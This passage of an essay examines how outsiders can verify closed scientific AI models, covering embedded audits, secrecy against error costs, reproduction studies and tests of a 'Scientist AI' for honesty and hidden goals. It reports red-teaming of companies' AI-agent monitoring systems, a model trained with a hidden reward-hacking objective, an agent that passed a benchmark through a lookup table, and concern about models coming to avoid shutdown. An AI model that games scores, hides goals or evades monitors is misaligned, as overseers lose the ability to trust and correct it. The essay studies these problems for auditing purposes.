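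Later work pays more attention to the company that runs the model. For a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Auditors who only query the models could miss flaws in the software that monitors them. In science, they could similarly miss a flaw in how a company chose which of its predictions to publish.

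Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are usually too vague to confirm or refute, and that outside investigators would do more good by producing new evidence than by verifying those claims. A claim that a predictor is "highly accurate" is similarly vague. An examiner could spend months confirming it and teach chemists less than they would learn from a new test on unfamiliar molecules.

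### Data rooms and code certificates

Statistical agencies have let outsiders study confidential data for decades. Researchers who want to use confidential records from the US Census Bureau submit a proposal, pass a background check and swear to protect the data for life. They can be imprisoned for disclosing it. They work in secure rooms and can take results out only after officials have checked that the results do not identify any person or business.

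Health researchers in England can analyse patient records without seeing them. On OpenSAFELY, a platform run from the University of Oxford, they write their code using dummy data. The platform then runs the code on the real records, releases only results that have passed a privacy check, and keeps a public log of the code it has run.

An AI developer could borrow this design by keeping its model on its own servers and running approved scientists' code there. Two features of the data rooms are especially worth copying. First, any qualified researcher can apply, including one who doubts a published result and wants to repeat the analysis. Second, officials decide what researchers may take out by applying rules written to protect privacy, whereas Anthropic decided for itself which evidence would help its competitors. A developer could publish such rules in advance, for example that examiners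 may always report error rates but never the model's size. It would also have to keep old versions of the model available.

Some economics journals add a check before publication. The American Economic Association employs a data editor whose team reruns authors' code. If the data are confidential, the editor can ask someone who already has access to run the code. A French certification agency, cascad, can send its own reviewer into a secure data centre to rerun an analysis and certify that it gives the reported numbers. *Nature* could have arranged a similar check for AlphaFold 3 when a reviewer asked for the code and did not get it.

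A certificate of this kind shows only that the reviewer reproduced the results, but the task is well defined, so two competent reviewers should reach the same answer. METR's task was much harder because both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

### Verifying logs and scores

Reviewers can do some useful checks without access to the code or the model. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, proposed two such checks for machine-learning papers in September. They had found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five leading conferences they studied. They did not expect conferences to make authors release code, so they looked for something authors could share more easily.

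One check uses experiment logs, the records that software keeps while a model trains and runs. Authors would submit the logs with the paper, and reviewers would compare them with the reported results. The other check uses the model's raw predictions and the short program that scores them. Authors would submit both so that a reviewer could recalculate the score. Five experienced reviewers tried this second check. A simple scoring program took them about 5 minutes on average and a longer one 45 minutes to an hour, much less than a full review. The conference would then publish a rating for each check, with "unavailable" as the rating if the authors had submitted nothing.

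The same method would work for a closed predictor. If the developer released its 200 predictions with the outcomes, anyone could recalculate the Brier score and catch a mistake. Hicsonmez and colleagues concede that authors could forge the predictions, and that logs cannot rule out that a model had seen the test answers. Committing to the predictions before the outcomes were known would prevent both problems, so the two methods work well together.

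Hicsonmez and colleagues would also like an independent server to run private code while an AI auditor checks it for tricks such as answers written into the program. They think this setup would be too expensive and complicated in the near future. Embedded examiners could do much the same job on the developer's own computers.

### Dependence on the company

METR is funded by donations. It refuses funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones, although it uses large amounts of free computing from them (METR). In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments.

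METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with them shaped the pilot of February and March 2026. It contested relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Companies could also withdraw without any announcement. All four companies named in the report stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left because the findings looked bad.

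In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

But METR has criticised Anthropic and kept its access. METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic gave METR more access a few months later. This is encouraging, though Anthropic had publicly promised stronger outside assessment in the meantime and would have been embarrassed to exclude its best-known evaluator. A legal right of access would be safer than relying on a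 company's wish to avoid embarrassment.

### Few examiners with similar backgrounds

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that many of these METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants. During the Anthropic investigation, one team member received and declined a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague who had no such conflict to review that person's work.

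Even honest examiners can miss the same faults if they share a background. Suppose each examiner finds 70% of serious faults. If their misses were independent, four examiners together would miss only 0.8% of these faults. But suppose none of them knows how to look for 20% of the faults, and each independently finds 87.5% of the rest. Each still finds 70% overall, but the four together miss about 20%, and adding a fifth like them would hardly help.

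The companies could reduce this problem by choosing examiners from different fields. OpenAI's list is a start, since it includes Goodfire, which specialises in the internal workings of models. But METR is on both companies' lists, so they partly rely on the same judgement. For a drug-discovery model, a structural biologist from a rival laboratory might notice faults that four AI safety organisations would miss. The cryptographers who examined Anthropic's lattice papers before publication were also a small group, but anyone could read the papers afterwards and look for faults they had missed.

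### Taking the examiners' word

Cotra accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie. But she thinks outsiders should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions, rather than also having to trust the evaluators' judgement. Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders tell good evaluators from lenient ones, which makes it harder for a company to hire a lenient one. METR's assessment of Anthropic, six weeks after her essay, did not meet this standard. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

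That judgement is somewhat more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Anthropic also broadly agrees with the conclusions, although it is about to sell shares and may welcome investors hearing that its research is speeding up.

METR could strengthen the arrangement by publishing a hash of the full report, with an agreement to release the text once the secrets were too old to help competitors. Readers could not check the evidence until then, but METR would know they eventually would. A second group could also read the full report now and say whether the conclusions follow from it.

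A committee of the British Parliament has asked to be that second group. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026) refused the request on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons for not publishing something don't justify withholding it from a committee that can protect it. Few members of Parliament could assess the evidence themselves, but they could appoint advisers who can, and they would not need Anthropic's goodwill for their next investigation.

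## Does secrecy hide more errors than it prevents misuse?

For most scientific models, secrecy probably does more harm by hiding errors than it prevents by stopping misuse, because nearly all these models make mistakes and few would be much use to a criminal. Secrecy is easier to defend for a small number of details, such as those that would help somebody make a virus more contagious, but only while it keeps them hard to find.

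### Comparing the two harms

If letting anyone use the model would add expected misuse harm of m per year, and secrecy keeps the capability scarce for T years, then secrecy prevents expected harm of m × T.

The harm it causes depends on the errors that outsiders would have found. Let k be the number of serious errors that outsiders would find sooner than the developer, c the harm each error does per year, and D the extra years that each one stays in use. On these two counts alone, secrecy is worthwhile if

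mT > kcD.

Suppose releasing a biological model would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, which is 10 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that the model has two errors, each causing three deaths a year, and that outsiders would have found them two years sooner if it had been released. Secrecy then causes 12 deaths. If it keeps the capability scarce for three years, it prevents 30 expected deaths, more than it causes. If somebody else builds an equivalent model after six months, it prevents only 5, fewer than it causes.

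Secrecy can keep hiding errors long after its benefits have ended. Once a criminal builds a private copy of a model, the capability is no longer scarce, but honest users of the original still can't inspect it. Similarly, the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report may stop being useful to competitors years before any reader can check it.

Prevented misuse is also harder to measure than hidden errors, because researchers can count errors once somebody has found them but can't count attacks that never happened. Any estimate of m is mostly a judgement about rare disasters, and two sensible people's estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred.

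### Two closed models that fell short

The patient-record software that Epic Systems supplies to American hospitals includes a closed model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

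Epic's fact sheet listed the model's accuracy as 76% to 83%. These figures are AUCs, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so guessing would achieve 50%. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021) and got 63%. They left out scores from after a clinician had already intervened, when a warning would have been no use (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*).

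*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were right. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, so in 1,000 stays the model would catch about 23 of the 70 cases, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to doctors. He also called for more open-source models that outsiders can easily validate and that hospitals can turn off if they prove useless (Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021)).

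Secrecy was only partly to blame for the delay. The Michigan team could test the model without its formula because their hospital was already running it and knew which patients had developed sepsis. Any other customer could have run the same test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them. If Epic had published the formula, researchers at hospitals that didn't use its software could also have tested it, and they would have had less reason to assume customers had already done so.

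It is also hard to say how many patients the errors harmed. A missed alert matters only if the staff fail to notice the sepsis themselves, and the model's accuracy depended heavily on where it was used. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 47%, which is worse than guessing, to 83%, the top of Epic's range.

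Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis and learns from each hospital's data (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). In a test on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, its AUC was between 82% and 92%, although most alerts were still false. The new version is also proprietary, so outside criticism may have improved the model without making it public.

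Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. Google had compared 50 million search terms with official flu records and kept 45, which it never published. It revised the system after the first version missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009. In the winter of 2012–13, the system's peak estimate was about twice the official figure. David Lazer and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2014, found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. A simple projection from official figures a few weeks old was more accurate.

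Outsiders could find this failure because both the estimates and the official figures were public. They had much more trouble finding the cause. Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's changes to its search engine had altered what people typed, but they could not test this properly without the 45 search terms. They did show that combining Google's estimates with older official figures gave better results than either alone, so outsiders could partly correct the model without seeing inside it.

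Neither model had much potential for misuse. Someone who knew Google's search terms could have distorted the estimates by searching for them repeatedly, but that would only have been a nuisance. With m so close to zero, secrecy could hardly have been worthwhile to anyone but the companies, however long it lasted.

### Open work has errors too

Errors in a model may go unfound even after it is opened. In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published an attempt to reproduce the most prominent papers at the machine-learning conference ICML. The conference had chosen 168 of 23,918 submissions for talks. SAI's AI agents downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with each paper's claims.

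More than a third of the 168 papers had no public code. The agents completed 105 reproductions, and only 8 of those confirmed more than 80% of a paper's claims, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. Another 26 confirmed between 40% and 80%. (程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, counts the same 8 out of 92 papers, those with at least five testable claims. Either way, it is fewer than one in ten.)

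Many of the unconfirmed claims may still be true. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims confirmed, or 42% to 50% excluding experiments that the agents did not run, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Common problems included missing files and broken software. Four papers relied on models that their developers had since taken offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

SAI also found errors that only open materials could have revealed. The main advantage one paper claimed for its method was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters. In the released model, 6.31% had been trained, about eight times as many. If the model had not been released, readers would probably still believe the smaller number.

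Fully rerunning one of these papers would cost a median of about $8,900 at Google's public computing prices, and 17 of them would cost more than $100,000 each. Few academics can spend that much to check a stranger's work. The AI company Hugging Face took a cheaper approach and invited volunteers with coding agents to test ICML papers for 19 days. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced 266 and found at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper.

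Reading the code takes less work than running everything. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) used an AI system to compare 100 papers from another leading conference with their code. The system reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers that had code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% either incorrect or trivial. The system's findings therefore seem fairly reliable, but the review does not show how many errors it missed.

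Economists have shared their materials for longer, because several leading journals require authors to publish their data and code. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran 4,452 of these packages through an AI workflow, which flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). Schwartz did this work as a contractor for Anthropic. The total does not separate a misprinted figure in an appendix from a mistake that overturns the conclusion, so it does not show what share of economics papers are wrong.

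More worryingly, the same project also found that in 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%, enough to double it or reverse its sign. Anyone with an article's package could have discovered this, and some packages had been public for many years.

In the past, releasing a model would have exposed fewer errors than advocates of openness might hope, because so few people looked for them. That is changing quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI models detect errors in studies of government policies. The best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and 99% in July 2026. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. As checking gets cheaper, outsiders will find more of the errors in whatever is open, so keeping a model closed will hide more errors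 that they would have found.

The developer of a closed model can run the same checkers and may find most of the errors itself. But it has less reason than an outsider to look for embarrassing ones, and nobody can make it publish what it finds.

### How quickly can AI agents rebuild a closed tool?

AI also makes it easier to rebuild a tool that its developer has kept closed, which shortens T. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, October 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, measured this for three biological tools. ProteinMPNN, which proposes amino-acid sequences that should fold into a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures, are both open. The third tool designs drug-like molecules and is closed, although a public paper describes its method. *ReproBAIT* does not name it, for commercial reasons.

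Four AI coding agents each had 12 hours with one graphics processor and no internet access. They received training data and made three attempts with only the abstract of the tool's paper and three with the whole paper. A separate computer then tested what they built. The table shows the best score with the whole paper, as a percentage of the original tool's score on the same measure.

| Tool | What the test measured | Best score | Average cost per attempt |
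|---|---|---|---|
| Closed molecular tool | How many of the generated molecules were chemically valid | 101% | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN | How much of a natural protein's sequence it recovered | 112.5% | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3 | How many of the generated structures passed a refolding test | 60%, leaving out lookup tables | $31 |

A score above 100% does not mean that the agent built a better tool, because the agent was optimising for one measure, unlike the original developers. Chemical validity is also a weak test, since a valid molecule may do nothing useful. The results therefore did not show that the agents had copied whatever makes the closed tool valuable or dangerous.

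No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match it, but had built a lookup table of known protein structures instead of a model that generates new ones. Claude Opus 5's two best attempts produced almost no structures with beta sheets, a common protein feature found in 98 of the 100 structures from the original. Twelve hours may have been too short, since the developers' own training code scored zero with the same time and hardware.

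The agents also had help that a real imitator might lack. Muthupandiyan and colleagues supplied the data that the open tools' papers had used, and about a million molecules as a substitute for the closed tool's data. If a tool depends on a company's private measurements, an imitator would have to steal them or repeat the experiments, which could take years. The agents may also have remembered some of the open tools' code from training. An AI judge saw signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN but only 3 of the 24 at the closed tool. The closed tool is therefore better evidence that withholding code gives little protection, at least for a simple tool.

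Withholding the paper gave little protection either. When the agents had the full paper instead of the abstract, their average score on ProteinMPNN rose from 84.5% to 92.2%, and their score on the closed tool hardly changed. A developer who cuts a paper's methods section may therefore inconvenience scientists who want to evaluate the method and do little to delay an imitator.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues point out that rebuilding also supports independent verification. The open rebuild of AlphaFold 3 took a consortium more than a year, whereas a chemist could pay an agent $20 for a rough copy of a simpler tool and test it on unfamiliar molecules the next day. But the copy is a limited check on the original. The agents could use any design, so a matching score does not confirm that the published method works as described. A copy may also not share the original's mistakes. Easy rebuilding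 therefore weakens secrecy's protection against misuse more than it helps expose hidden errors, because an imitator gets the capability while users of the original still don't learn what is wrong with it.

### Publishing part of a result

Developers can also publish a result and withhold only the dangerous details. The best-known attempt to do this involved H5N1 bird flu, which has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

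In December 2011, an American government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. But independent checking requires repeating them. Other flu researchers also wanted to know the mutations so that they could look for them in wild birds and poultry.

Giving the details only to people who needed them was the obvious compromise, but no system existed for deciding who those people were. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set one up quickly enough and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of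 June.

Secrecy had also distorted the debate about the danger. Early news reports gave many people the impression that Fouchier's virus both spread through the air and killed the ferrets that caught it that way. He explained in February that those ferrets had not died. Because they could not read the paper, most people in the debate had spent about two months discussing a more frightening experiment than the real one.

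No attack is known to have followed publication, but this is very weak evidence that publication was safe. Even if publication had added a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack each year, the chance of seeing none by 2026 would have been 99.9%.

By 2025, scientists had a working version of the compromise. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous requests. A team led by Microsoft researchers, working only on computers, found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that some of this software missed. The team told the software's makers and spent months helping them write patches before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. The patched software caught, on average, about 97% of the altered versions most likely to work.

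The paper describes the problem and the improvement, but the sensitive data and code are available only through tiered access. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, reviews each request and requires a stronger reason for access to more hazardous material. *Science* agreed to this arrangement, which allows the nonprofit to release material more widely if that material becomes less hazardous.

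Tiered access is much better for checking than the redaction proposed in 2011, because a sceptical scientist can apply to see the evidence. But requiring an application reduces the number of people who will look. The ICML volunteers needed nobody's permission to test 2,226 papers, and many of them would not have bothered to apply. The system's value for checking also depends on whether the reviewers approve critics as readily as collaborators. They could show this by publishing how many requests they receive, how many they refuse, and their reasons for refusing.

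### When secrecy is worth its cost

Secrecy is most useful when defenders can use the time to fix something. The makers of the screening software needed months to write their patches, and delaying publication probably did very little harm. The same is true of the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies reported in December 2026. In such cases, researchers can publish the details once most people have installed the patch. Nobody can patch a flu virus, so the H5N1 details would have had to stay secret until vaccines were much better, and other laboratories would probably have found similar mutations before then.

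If a model could both guide medical treatment and help someone cause an outbreak, hidden errors could do more harm than misuse, or less. But people checking a model often need different information from people trying to misuse it. Epic could have published how it defined sepsis and how its model performed at each hospital without giving anyone a dangerous ability. The developer of a biological model could publish the model's failures and its accuracy on unfamiliar molecules, which would expose errors but be little help to someone trying to rebuild the model.

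Training data are harder to divide in this way. ReproBAIT suggests that withholding data may protect a tool better than withholding code, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend more work on controlling access to data. But checkers also need the data to see whether test answers leaked into them, so tiered access suits training data fairly well.

AI is strengthening the case for both openness and secrecy. It lets outsiders find errors more easily and rebuild simple tools in a day, but more capable models could also do more damage in the wrong hands. Nobody has measured that damage well enough to say which change matters more. Secrecy about the code probably already achieves very little for a tool as simple as ProteinMPNN, but it may still keep a capability scarce for years if the model needs private data and enormous computing power.

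A developer that withholds something for safety could publish its own estimate of T. If it expects a secret to last three years but outsiders rebuild the tool in six months, they will have reason to doubt its next estimate.

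## Can outsiders confirm that a scientist AI is honest, calibrated and free of goals?

Outsiders could confirm that a scientist AI is calibrated on the kinds of questions they test. They might catch it giving dishonest answers or pursuing a goal, but no known test could show that it never does either. They have no system to test yet, because LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, is still building one.

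Companies train today's leading models to imitate people and then to give answers people approve of. Bengio worries that either stage can give a model goals nobody chose, such as avoiding being shut down. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that would learn differently, and gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to make it dangerous.

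### How the predictor would learn

The developer would first rewrite the training text to separate facts from reports. If a manufacturer claims on its website that compound A is safe, the rewritten text records who made the claim and when. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved statements count as facts. Whenever the predictor has to explain why somebody made a claim, it must also estimate whether the claim is true. Users can then ask whether the claim is true instead of what people say about it.

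Suppose the other evidence gives compound A a 50% chance of being safe. Its manufacturer would call it safe 90% of the time if it was safe and 60% of the time if it was not, so manufacturers in this position say "safe" 75% of the time overall. A model that imitated their websites would output "safe" at the same rate. Given the manufacturer's claim, though, the chance that compound A is safe is (0.5 × 0.9)/0.75, or 60%, which is the answer Scientist AI should give.

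The 60% is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from some starting assumptions and the evidence. Training pushes the predictor towards the posterior for every question it might face. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers approximate the posterior and do not depend on the effects they will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for example if its data are misleading.

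The last requirement is that training never rewards the effects of a prediction. The developer may score the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data. The developer may not reward an answer because of what happened after its release, or choose between saved versions by how accurate they were in use. The predictor can still forecast what its own answers would cause, as it forecasts anything else.

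Separate software decides which answers to release. It uses the predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the chance of a harm specified by the designers, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that giving the user this answer would lead to harm, so the software withholds it.

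### The safety argument

Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of possible predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

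They offer that number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption, because one misunderstanding could cause every error. If 1% of predictors misread what counts as psychological harm and therefore approved all 10,000 replies, that 1% would be dangerous.

The theorem itself compares predictors with similar loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss among randomly initialised networks, before training starts. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then at every stage of training,

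chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000. If C is instead a million, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because few patterns of error would cause a particular disaster. They expect C to be modest because training includes no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Both expectations are plausible for a harm that requires thousands of unrelated mistakes, but nobody can calculate either number directly.

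Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar loss. Finding none would prove much less, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. If a random sample of 3,000 predictors contained no dangerous ones, researchers could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.1% of predictors were dangerous. Such a sample would be hard to collect, because randomly initialised networks almost never predict as well as trained ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how common rare states are.

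The argument also depends on the safety check working over a series of answers. Suppose each answer raises the odds of a disaster by 1%, which the check allows. If the effects compound, 1,000 such answers multiply the odds by about 21,000, turning a one-in-a-million risk into a 2% risk. Bengio and colleagues say that, in each deployment, developers must either test for this compounding or assume it does not happen.

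Even if C is not small, a weaker result holds. With enough training, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same check. But real developers must stop training before that point, and the result gives little assurance about the predictors they end up with.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument does not cover misuse of the predictor, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

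### What queries, weights and training records could show

The claims about Scientist AI need different kinds of access to test.

| Claim | What outsiders would need | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Its probabilities match what happens | Queries, sealed answers and time | Whether it is calibrated on similar questions |
| Its answers do not contradict each other | Queries | Some of its errors |
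| It keeps facts apart from reports | Queries in both forms | Whether it does so in the cases tested |
| Its answers leave out nothing that the network has learned | Weights | Some omissions |
| Its training text was correctly labelled | Training data | The error rate in a sample |
| Training never rewarded the effects of its answers | Training code and records of every version | Whether the recorded process followed the rule |
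| It has no goals | All of the above | Evidence either way, but no proof |

Calibration is the easiest claim to test, using the sealed predictions and proper scores described earlier. But a predictor can be calibrated without being honest in Bengio's sense, or the reverse. If the training data lacked failed trials that companies had hidden, the posterior might give a drug a 70% chance of success when similar drugs succeed only half the time. An honest predictor would report 70% and so fail the calibration test.

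Outsiders could compare the predictor's answers with the posterior for invented problems, but for most questions the posterior is too complicated for anyone to calculate. Suppose one bag contains 70% red balls and another 30%. Someone picks a bag at random and draws two red balls from it, replacing the first before drawing again. The chance that they picked the first bag is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. A predictor has failed if its answer is very different, but it may still be dishonest about drugs even if it answers correctly.

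Auditors who had the weights could look for information in the network that its answers leave out. Safety researchers call the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI would address it partly through a component called the Explainer, which proposes reasons for an answer in ordinary language. The predictor gives each reason a probability, and those probabilities feed into the final answer. Auditors could therefore read some of the reasoning behind a forecast. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could still contain knowledge that nobody can express in words, and do not claim to have solved the problem.

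The rule against rewarding consequences applies to how the developer trains the predictor, so outsiders can learn little from its answers alone about whether the developer followed the rule. Bengio and colleagues call their formal version of the rule "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior". For example, a company might train five versions and keep the one that customers like best. That selection would break the rule even if the training code for each version were faultless. Auditors would need records of all five versions, including the four the company discarded.

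Records are also the best way to learn whether a model was trained from scratch. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that his mathematical guarantees require this. A developer could save a lot of money by adapting an existing language model, but would lose the guarantees, and outsiders who could only query the result might not notice the difference.

### Do the answers fit together?

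The consistency checks described earlier can also work on just two answers. Suppose a predictor gives a compound a 30% chance of passing its trial and a 40% chance of both passing and winning approval. At least one number is wrong, because the chance of two events both happening can never exceed the chance of the first.

Someone who used these probabilities as prices would be certain to lose money. They would charge 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the compound passes, and pay 40 cents for one that pays $1 if it passes and wins approval. That leaves them down 10 cents. If the compound fails, neither ticket pays, and if it passes and wins approval, the payments cancel out, so the loss stays at 10 cents. If it passes without approval, they lose another dollar.

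Bengio and colleagues propose further checks that suit this design. The predictor should give the same answer when auditors rephrase a question or translate it into French. It should usually give different answers to "compound A is safe" and "the manufacturer said that compound A is safe". Auditors could also ask about subjects such as politics, where the training data contain many claims but few established facts, to see whether the predictor still distinguishes claims from facts.

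Passing all these checks would not prove that the predictor was honest. Suppose its data imply a 40% chance that compound A damages the liver, but it answers every question as if this were impossible. It then gives low chances of side effects, lawsuits and a recall, and high chances of approval and good sales. These answers can all obey the rules of probability, because they would be right if the compound were harmless.

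A coherent lie like this should make a predictor explain its training data less well, so training should discourage it. But outsiders would need the loss on the relevant data to check whether training had done so, because one false belief about one compound might barely change the total loss.

The predictor might also fail to report something it had learned. Bengio (2025) argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that, with enough data and computing power, such a system would still not confidently assert a falsehood. The 2026 paper makes this claim more precise. For example, it counts a failure when the predictor gives a probability above 95% and the posterior is below 90%, and it shows that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. The proof assumes that the predictor's answers approach the posterior on the questions people ask, so it leaves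 open most of what a sceptic would want to know.

In the same talk, Bengio said he could not completely rule out the meaning of the predictor's statements drifting during training. For instance, "safe" might come to mean "approved by a regulator". He suggested checking the meanings against those of an ordinary language model. That would catch the crudest cases, but a language model trained on the same text could easily share a subtler misunderstanding.

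### Looking for goals

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. This definition suggests a test in which auditors swap two equally likely outcomes and check whether the predictor's answers swap too.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves left or right along a number line. Within limits, each published forecast makes itself come true, so a predictor could steer the marker. If the predictor gives a 60% chance of a move to the right at +3, it should give a 60% chance of a move to the left at −3. A predictor steering the marker to +5 would fail because it would favour a move to the right from both places, but one steering it to 0 would pass because 0 is its own mirror image.

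Real situations seldom have such exact mirror images, and Bengio and colleagues present the symmetry as a design specification, not a practical test that outsiders could run. Auditors could still try a rough version by describing two drugs with identical evidence, one from the predictor's developer and one from a rival, and then swapping the company names. It would be suspicious if the predictor always gave the higher probability to the drug carrying its developer's name, although a company's name can also carry real information about the quality of its research.

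Outsiders can also check whether past errors lean in one direction. Suppose 20 forecasts about the developer's own drugs turn out to be badly wrong, and 18 of them were too optimistic. If errors in each direction were equally likely, 18 or more would be too optimistic in only about one in 5,000 such audits. This result would be good evidence of bias, but it would not prove that the predictor had a goal, because the developer's own optimistic reports could have misled it.

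Tests of goal-directedness on existing models have mostly studied goals that the tester supplies. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave language models tasks and measured how fully the models used their abilities to complete them. Most models did not use their full abilities, and the results were fairly consistent across tasks. But the tester has to know the goal to use this method, so it cannot directly find a hidden one.

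Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied the harder problem the same year. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that score models' answers during training, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. This supports giving auditors more than query access, though one failure by one team is limited evidence. The successful teams also had training data that included documents describing the errors, an advantage they might lack in practice because a goal that arose by accident would leave no such documents.

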